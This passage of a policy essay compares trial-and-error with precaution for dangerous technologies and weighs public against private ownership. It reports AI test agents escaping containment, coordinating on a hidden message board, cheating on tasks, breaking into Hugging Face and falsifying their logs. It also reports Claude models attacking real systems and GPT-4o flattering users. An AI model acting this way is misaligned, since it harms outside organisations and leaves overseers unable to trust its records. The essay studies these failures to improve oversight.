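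Pooling computing power in a national laboratory would also reduce the number of independent attempts. The laboratory could keep several teams working on different designs, as Groves did in the Manhattan Project, but each team would have only part of the computing power. If the laboratory put all of it into one run, that run would be larger, but there would be no other design to fall back on if it failed.

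### What would settle the question

Researchers could learn more from a large set of projects than from a few famous ones. The set would have to include cancelled programmes and bankrupt firms as well as successes. For each project, they would measure the time from a common starting point, such as the first serious proposal, until the product met a fixed standard. They would also record how much money and legal priority each project received, and how much earlier public research it drew on.

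A direct trial would be better still. A government could give the same specification, budget and computing power to one of its own laboratories and to several companies, and have outside experts decide when each had succeeded. A single company could give a misleading result, as Boeing and SpaceX show. An AI model for designing new materials would suit the trial, since a failed attempt would do little harm. The result would still leave some doubt about a national AGI project, which would be far larger and impossible to repeat under the other form.

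## When early release makes a dangerous technology safer

A firm can make a dangerous technology safer by releasing it early if its failures are small, visible, attributable and correctable. If any of these conditions is not met, the firm may just be taking the same risk repeatedly.

### Learning and exposure

If each release carries a 0.5 percent chance of an irrecoverable failure, the chance that n releases all avoid one is 0.995^n, which is 90 percent for 20 releases and 61 percent for 100. If engineers instead learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the risk per release falls from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, then 0.125 percent and so on, and the total risk stays below 1 percent however many releases follow.

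With AI, the danger may also grow between releases, because each model can do more than the last. If each release were a tenth more dangerous than the one before and nobody learned anything, the chance of getting through 20 releases safely would fall to 75 percent. If engineers learned enough to remove a tenth of the danger each time, the risk would still fall by only 1 percent from one release to the next (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

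Nobody knows the real figures, and a record without disasters is weak evidence about them. A firm with a 14 percent chance of disaster per release would still have about a 5 percent chance of making 20 releases without one. To rule out a risk above 0.5 percent per release with 95 percent confidence, a firm would need about 600 equally risky releases without a disaster.

It is also hard to tell how much more capable each new model is than the last. OpenAI wants to set capability thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are difficult to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

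### Starship's planned failures

SpaceX expects some of its test rockets to fail. The early flights of Starship, its largest rocket, carried no crew and flew mostly over water, with sensors recording what went wrong. Explosions were obvious and easy to trace to SpaceX, and engineers could change the next vehicle before it flew. At the first launch, in April 2023, the engines blasted a crater under the launch pad and spread dust over a town about six miles away. SpaceX then installed a water-cooled steel plate to protect the pad.

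Some later failures affected people far from the test site. In January 2025, during Starship's seventh test flight, the upper stage broke up near the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Atlantic. Debris reportedly damaged a car there, and airliners had to circle or divert. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) documents, that three aircraft carrying about 450 people had been in more danger than the public knew.

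SpaceX traced the loss to vibrations several times stronger than its tests had produced. The FAA let the company fly again on March 6, before the investigation closed. The upper stage broke up again, disrupting about 240 airline flights, and SpaceX attributed the failure to a different fault. Finding a new fault after fixing another is normal in a test programme, but this one affected airline passengers who had not agreed to take part.

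Before Starship's ninth flight, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the zone it closed to aircraft, to about 1,600 nautical miles, and required SpaceX to launch outside busy hours. SpaceX could learn as much from an explosion over an empty zone as from one over airliners, so the restriction protected outsiders while hindering the engineers little.

### The warning aboard Titan

OceanGate, an American company, carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In a 2019 blog post explaining why it had not asked an independent body to certify the vessel, the company argued that briefing outsiders on every innovation before trying it in practice was "anathema to rapid innovation". On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

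The US Coast Guard concluded in its 2025 report that the deaths were preventable. OceanGate had relied on sensors to warn of damage to Titan's carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan came up from a dive, and the sensors then recorded a change in how the hull strained under pressure. The company did not properly investigate. It stored Titan outdoors over the Canadian winter and took passengers down again the next year. The Coast Guard also found that managers had threatened to dismiss staff to keep them quiet. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations after he raised concerns about the hull.

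Titan's earlier dives had produced the kind of warning that trial and error depends on, but the people who could have stopped the dives were also selling tickets for them. An outside certifier would not have had that reason to continue. The successful dives may also have given false comfort, because each one strained the same hull and could make failure on the next dive more likely.

### Precautions first, then trials

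Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, two American scholars of technology policy, worked out how to combine precaution with trial and error in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). They asked why the United States had so far avoided the disasters that people feared from toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They concluded that regulators and scientists had gradually developed a method, though nobody had designed it as a whole.

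Under this method, people first assume that errors will happen and limit the worst harm an error could do. When they are unsure how much protection they need, they choose more. They then test the risks instead of waiting for accidents, and tighten or relax the precautions as evidence comes in. Because they cannot study everything, they study the worst possibilities first. The method lets people run the trials that Wildavsky wanted while keeping mistakes correctable, as Collingridge advised.

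Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the danger that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that sorted experiments by presumed danger. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. As studies suggested that most experiments were safer than biologists had feared, officials relaxed the rules in stages.

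The method works only if the first layer of protection holds. Morone and Woodhouse described how nuclear regulators lost confidence in that layer during the 1960s, when reactors grew so large that a containment building might not hold a melted core. Regulators then had to rely more on preventing accidents. The book's evidence has another weakness, because a few decades without a catastrophe could partly reflect luck.

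### A faulty update withdrawn

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Users posted examples within days. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and restored the previous version.

OpenAI published its explanation in early May. The model's results had looked good in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the fault. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases and to give testers' impressions more weight.

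The cycle worked because users could see the fault and OpenAI could identify the version responsible and withdraw it. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, so the trial was small only in that most users suffered little harm. Less obvious harms can last longer. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide over months of conversation. He died two weeks before the update, so restoring the earlier version could not have removed the danger they allege. OpenAI denies responsibility.

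### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model it never intended to release.

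The company had several chances to stop the agents. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
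| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal software store, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, tightened access and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
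| July 19–20 | Another alert led staff to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI linked the two incidents, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They gained nothing by it. Many already had the answers they needed, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them as well.

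Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

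The failure was small in that Hugging Face recovered. Warning signs were visible well before the attack, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some and did not act on others. Attribution took a week from the end of the attack and depended on the two companies comparing stolen credentials. Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they examined. It is harder for a developer to learn from its logs if the model under test can edit them.

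The fault was difficult to correct because the model was also learning. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training may have been reinforcing the fault while staff overlooked it.

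The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not cover the missed warnings. They agreed with OpenAI to focus on July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Most of the evidence about May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes.

OpenAI has since searched for similar cases. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and the Hugging Face case remained the most serious it had found.

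### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open.

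The models behaved differently when they reached real systems. One identified its target as probably real and carried on, reading several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers before the registry removed it. A third stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen sensitive information. The instructions were wrong, which explains why a model would start such an attack, but explains less well why one continued after it had recognised that its target was a real company.

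Both companies had trouble detecting breaches. Anthropic took about three months to discover its first, and might have taken longer if a competitor had not disclosed a breach of its own, which led Anthropic to check its records. Supporters of open commercial development would expect one firm's published failure to help another in this way.

### Harm before release

In these incidents, private tests harmed outsiders. This contradicts the doctrine of iterative deployment, which assumes that society is first exposed to the risk at public release, so a fault found in private testing should not harm outsiders.

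OpenAI's rules had made much the same distinction. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the company deployed a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, but required them during development only if the model reached the higher "Critical" level. The risk procedures in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models the company had released externally, and only "in some cases" to those it used internally.

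Private testing can be riskier than release in some ways. Developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Samaa TV's *Anthropic reveals three AI security incidents during internal evaluations* notes that Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, ran without the extra protections on its public models. Customers cannot complain about a model they have never used, and the people it harms may not know it exists. Trials also add up quickly. OpenAI's tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents, so counting each public release as one exposure greatly understates how often something could go wrong.

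Ordinary internal work carries risks too. In October, Anthropic described cases from testing and internal use in which its models had acted on real websites without permission, including submitting a sensitive form. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies and that the effects were minimal. The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

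The developers still had good reason to test before public release, because the tests revealed dangerous abilities that customers might otherwise have discovered. Morone and Woodhouse's method suggests containing the tests as carefully as biologists contained the first genetic experiments, and treating each run as a trial that could fail.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for the world. It also argued that its existing safeguards would have helped. In a repeat of the cybersecurity test, it found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

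That reply partly supports iterative deployment, because OpenAI had built those safeguards for products in public use, but the company had failed to use them in the test. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and staff use of models, which it considered the riskiest work. The hundredfold figure and the one-day warning come from tests OpenAI ran after it knew what the agents had done, and an unfamiliar attack would be harder to catch.

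In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another research model briefly reached the internet through a misconfiguration. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October. The company learns from finding such weaknesses before an agent does, but their existence also means that the July repairs were incomplete. One of the July investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot, and added that it "might be the last one we get".

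### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which developers of other safety-critical technologies already write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

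Before a training run, developers would need to make a case, backed by evidence, that the rewards do not encourage cheating, that the model cannot escape, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists records that nobody can alter and alerts that can automatically pause a run. Several senior managers would review the case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The performance reviews of the managers in charge would also hold them accountable for the case.

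These rules would have fixed only some of the July failures. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, but on June 27 staff did respond and decided that the test could go on. A rule OpenAI had announced in August addresses that mistake better, because it requires staff to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

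The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, but the attack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the reviews. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolation alone to contain them.

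*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Wildavsky objected to relying on foresight for the same reason, and a written argument cannot make that behaviour predictable. But a developer that has written down its assumptions can at least discover which one was wrong. If OpenAI had been required to state that its test agents could not communicate, the team that saw the message board in May would have had clear grounds to stop the work.

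### What would settle the question

For early release to make AI safer, developers would have to publish their failures in a form that outsiders could compare. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

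A list of incidents cannot show whether developers are learning, because it leaves out how much the models were used. If incidents doubled while agents worked ten times as many hours, the rate per hour would fall by 80 percent, but outsiders would suffer twice as many incidents. Developers would need to report both the total and the hourly rate, along with how severe each incident was, how long they took to notice it, and whether the same kind of fault returned after they fixed it.

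Outside assessors could test the last two points directly by secretly planting known faults in the test environments of successive models, measuring how quickly the developer found them, and checking whether its repairs also stopped related faults. The four groups that OpenAI admitted in November are a first step, since their initial work covers training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but cannot suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable.

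Even these tests could not measure the chance of an irrecoverable failure directly. Researchers would have to estimate it from near misses, which is reasonable only if the largest failures come from the same faults as small ones.

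## The safety records of public bodies and private firms

Governments and companies have both run reactors, power plants and water systems for decades, so researchers can compare their accidents and violations. If one kind of owner had a consistently better record, that would be a strong argument for giving it control of AI. But the two main theories of accidents in dangerous technologies suggest that ownership matters less than a system's design and how its operators organise their work.

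### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the Three Mile Island accident. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly triggers the next, so people have little time to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled.

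At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators then made two mistakes that were reasonable given the information they had. They thought the valve had closed, because a light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close it. They also cut the emergency water supply, because another instrument seemed to show that the reactor held too much water.

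Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, whoever runs it. Extra safety devices add more parts that can interact. Better management has limits too, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both, and he wanted societies to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

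Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. Their work on organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few failures became known as high-reliability theory. They studied US air traffic control, Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity operations, and the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. On the carriers, several people watched each landing, crews trained constantly, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing by reporting a danger. In an emergency, authority moved from the most senior officer to whoever knew most about the problem.

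Two of these organisations were public and one was private, so ownership does not explain their success. Reliability can vary within a single company. A gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in 2010, killing eight people, and one of the company's power lines started a wildfire in 2018 that killed 85.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft miles apart, which gives them time to correct an error. That makes the system less tightly coupled than the ones Perrow worried about most.

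### Nuclear weapons in the archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's control of nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls in formerly classified records, although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war had made the case look like a success for high-reliability theory.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed a war had begun. An officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway.

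In another case, a safety measure created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near Thule Air Base in Greenland to watch a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the station stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost both the radar and the crew assigned to report what had happened to it.

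In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be fully safe. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, so a single cause can disable several. Tight coupling spreads failures. The people involved also have their own interests to protect, which limits what the organisation learns from near misses.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations achieved unusually good safety records, and had never claimed that these organisations could prevent every accident. The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation is consistent with both views, since it could reflect skill, luck or both. The military had an obvious reason to prevent a detonation and no profits to protect, but commands still defended their reputations after near misses, as a company might.

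### Two lost space shuttles

NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed to stop hot gas escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after several flights from 1981 onwards. Each time, they studied the damage, decided that enough safety margin remained, and approved the next flight. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather would stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

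The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to stay on schedule. The rules allowed managers to accept slightly more damage each time, until a fault that would once have stopped a launch seemed ordinary.

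*Columbia* was lost in a similar way in February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Foam had fallen off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The official investigators, whom Vaughan assisted, found that NASA had not corrected the organisational faults behind the *Challenger* accident.

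The shuttle was a state programme, although contractors did much of the work. NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised Congress frequent flights at low cost, and that pressure affected its managers much as sales targets affect managers at a company. Private firms have made the same kind of mistake, as OceanGate did when it kept diving after the bang in Titan's hull, and as Boeing did with the 737 MAX between its two fatal crashes.

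The shuttle's accident rate is hard to compare with a private firm's. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5 percent. A spacecraft with the same loss rate would have a 74 percent chance of completing its first 20 flights without a loss, so a short record without deaths would not prove that a newer private vehicle was safer.

### The Navy's reactors

The *Columbia* investigators presented the US Navy's reactor programme as an example for NASA. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme, whose reactors power submarines and aircraft carriers, from the late 1940s until 1982. According to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, American naval vessels have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment.

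Admirers of the US Navy's reactor programme credit its single technical authority, which is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, attributes the programme's record largely to this combination of authority and technical skill. Admirers also credit the long tenure of its leaders. When Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order that put one director in charge of both the Navy and Energy Department parts of the programme for an eight-year term, according to the programme history published by NR-HA. One recent director served from August 2015 to January 2024 (Randall 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*). An official who will still be in charge after a reactor has been at sea for several years has more reason to worry about a weak weld than one who will soon move on.

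The third feature is the power to refuse. The programme's engineers can reject a contractor's work, and a ship whose crew fails a reactor examination may have to stay in port. That power depends on staff who can recognise poor work. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, by Krahn, a former engineer in the programme, suggests that the Energy Department copy the way the programme managed its personnel.

The Navy's success suggests that safety does not always require an outside regulator, since no outside body licenses its reactors. But researchers cannot tell how much each feature of the programme contributed, because it also had generous funding, carefully selected crews and decades of experience with similar reactors. Much of the evidence about its record comes from the government, and the record covers only reactor accidents. It therefore excludes the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963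 with 129 people aboard. Its reactor probably shut down automatically after another failure, leaving the crew without the power to surface.

In *Regulating Government* (2001), Davies and Probst called the Energy Department's other nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous waste problems. Most were part of the nuclear weapons complex, where managers put production ahead of waste disposal for decades. The same government therefore owned some of the best-run and worst-run nuclear facilities in the country, and private contractors did much of the work at both.

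### Nuclear plants after a sale

Researchers can learn more about ownership by following many plants as they change hands. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US commercial nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this by comparing changes in safety at plants that were sold with changes at plants that were not.

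Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from ten to six at the plants that were sold, and from ten to eight at the others. This method would attribute a reduction of only two to the sale, because shutdowns also fell by two at the plants that were not sold. It removes the effect of industry-wide trends, but it assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the sale.

Hausman found that safety at nuclear plants did not deteriorate, and probably improved, after they were sold. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports that the sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers were exposed to less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Electricity output rose by about ten percentage points at the same time, so any improvement in safety did not come from running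 the reactors less.

Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that is shut down for ten days, when electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, loses $9.6 million in sales. The utilities had less to lose, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Hausman warns that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. She also says that companies have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and that an owner about to retire a plant might skip repairs.

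Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. These studies give little support to the fear that profit-seeking owners would make the plants more dangerous, but the evidence that such owners made them safer is weak.

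Most of the sellers in the study were already private. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes them as regulated, investor-owned utilities. The sales changed how private owners earned their money, so the results are weak evidence about whether a government would have run the plants more safely, although people often take the study as evidence about privatisation.

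Changes across the industry were much larger than any effect of the sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted more than 500 unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1985 and about 50 in the 2007 fiscal year. After Three Mile Island, the commission had tightened its rules and the companies had set up their own inspection body. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a preprint by a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, links longer licence reviews to fewer reportable safety events later. Reactors that had long reviews may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that inspection matters.

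Plants report many safety events themselves, which weakens event counts as a measure of safety. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French reactors led managers to follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care over safety. A higher count may therefore only reflect more honest reporting.

### When governments regulate governments

Pollution and drinking-water laws apply to both public and private facilities, so their compliance can be compared directly. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that public managers find it harder to comply. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a city manager may have to persuade elected officials to raise water bills. Public bodies also have less to fear from a regulator, because fines are paid by the taxpayers it is trying to protect, and the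 Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy.

Konisky and Teodoro tested this with data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They allowed for differences in size, past violations, local incomes and other factors. The table compares public facilities with similar private ones.

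| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air pollution rule in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Becoming a high-priority air pollution violator | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Receiving any penalty for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
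| Receiving a fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Facing formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. A typical public water utility would commit one extra monitoring violation every five or six years, and one extra health violation every fifty years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference in air pollution violations was no longer statistically significant.

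Later studies confirm only part of this. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, also found more health violations at public water systems, but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. Such studies rely on an EPA database. According to *Private Water Utilities*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the EPA does not define the types of ownership for the states that supply the data or check their entries.

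The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied water pollution at 2,515 large facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. According to the KU Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, municipal sewage works broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, did so less often. Regulators also acted against the sewage works more often than against private facilities, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro would expect. Punishment reduced later violations at public facilities but had no significant effect at private ones.

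Davies and Probst reported that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the large facilities that seriously broke the Clean Water Act. That share could just reflect how many facilities governments own, since they owned 71 percent of those in Earnhart and Jacobson's sample.

The best evidence in favour of private ownership comes from water systems that cities sold to companies. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024), a working paper, compares systems sold in four states with similar ones that stayed public. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4, and an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 percent. The average system in the sample had 1.17 violations, so the result may not apply to systems that already had few or none. Rules also let the new owners earn a return on the equipment they installed, so they could profit by investing in cleaner water. Private systems tended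 to charge more, and poorer households may struggle to pay.

### What carries over to AI

Reactors and water systems are mature technologies. Their operators know the main hazards, regulators have set limits for them, and inspectors have counted violations in roughly the same way for years. A reactor also stays the same when its owner changes, while an AI company may replace its main model within three months. AI developers have no settled list of events they must count, so a company that searches its logs carefully could appear more dangerous than one that does not.

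The results for nuclear power also depend on a regulator that can close a plant. US officials limited some AI releases in 2026, but no agency routinely inspects developers and stops unsafe work. Without the threat of a shutdown, an AI company could earn more by continuing to sell a faulty model than by withdrawing it, and Hausman's explanation would not apply.

Konisky and Teodoro's argument raises a different problem for a state programme, which would be hard to penalise. A fine on a federal AI laboratory would move money between public accounts, and officials who thought the laboratory essential to national security would be reluctant to close it. The government would need other ways to enforce the rules, such as letting an independent official stop a training run or dismiss the managers responsible.

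Theories of accidents apply to AI better than accident statistics do, because they concern how parts interact rather than a particular technology. The message board that OpenAI's test agents shared before the Hugging Face attack was the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may overlook the same fault, as Sagan found with backup devices. Developers can reduce the danger by loosening the coupling, for example by making agents wait for approval before they act on outside systems. Companies and government laboratories could both do this, though it would make the agents slower and less useful.

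A public body or a private firm could also copy the Navy's reactor programme by giving a single technical authority the power to refuse. The authority's eight-year term would be harder to copy, since it is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. The Navy's engineers also had decades to refine similar designs, and they did not have to worry about losing customers to a competitor if they were delayed.

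### A fairer test of ownership

Severe accidents are too rare to compare owners directly, so studies of ownership have to rely on lesser failures, as studies of early release do. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, a group of 50 would have one about every 200 years. It would take many centuries to show that another group of 50 was twice as dangerous.

A better study would follow facilities that moved from public to private ownership and others that went the opposite way. If private ownership itself improved safety, violations should fall after a sale and rise after a public takeover. If they fell in both cases, new management or new investment would be a more likely explanation. Outside inspectors would have to count violations by the same rules before and after each transfer, so that a change in how honestly facilities reported them was not mistaken for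 a change in safety.

A trial comparing the speed of public and private AI teams could also compare their safety, if independent investigators recorded every unauthorised action by the teams' AI agents. Some teams of each kind would work under an inspector with the power to stop them, and others would not. Researchers could then see whether ownership or oversight affected safety more, at least for failures that happen often enough to count.

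## What secrecy protects and what it hides

Comparing the safety of two operators depends on both reporting their failures honestly. Secrecy can prevent honest reporting, but it can also keep a bomb design or a set of model weights away from a hostile state. Governments and companies both keep secrets, though often from different people.

Under state classification, officials restrict information they decide could harm national security if revealed, and anyone who reveals it without permission can go to prison. The information is kept from foreign governments, the public and most of the state's own employees. Under trade secrecy, a company uses contracts, passwords and lawsuits to keep valuable methods from its competitors, although a competitor may legally work out the same method independently. An organisation needs no legal basis to keep quiet about its failures to the people it has harmed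 or the officials who could stop it, but it may give classification or trade secrecy as an excuse.

### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

Leslie Groves based the Manhattan Project's security on compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information needed for the job. At Oak Ridge, thousands of operators adjusted dials without knowing that they were separating uranium for a bomb, so a spy among them could have described little more than the building.

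Groves allowed an exception to compartmentalization at Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to gather the bomb's designers at one remote site so that they could talk freely, and the scientists held a regular colloquium on the whole project. The Army fenced the site and censored the mail to keep what they shared from getting out.

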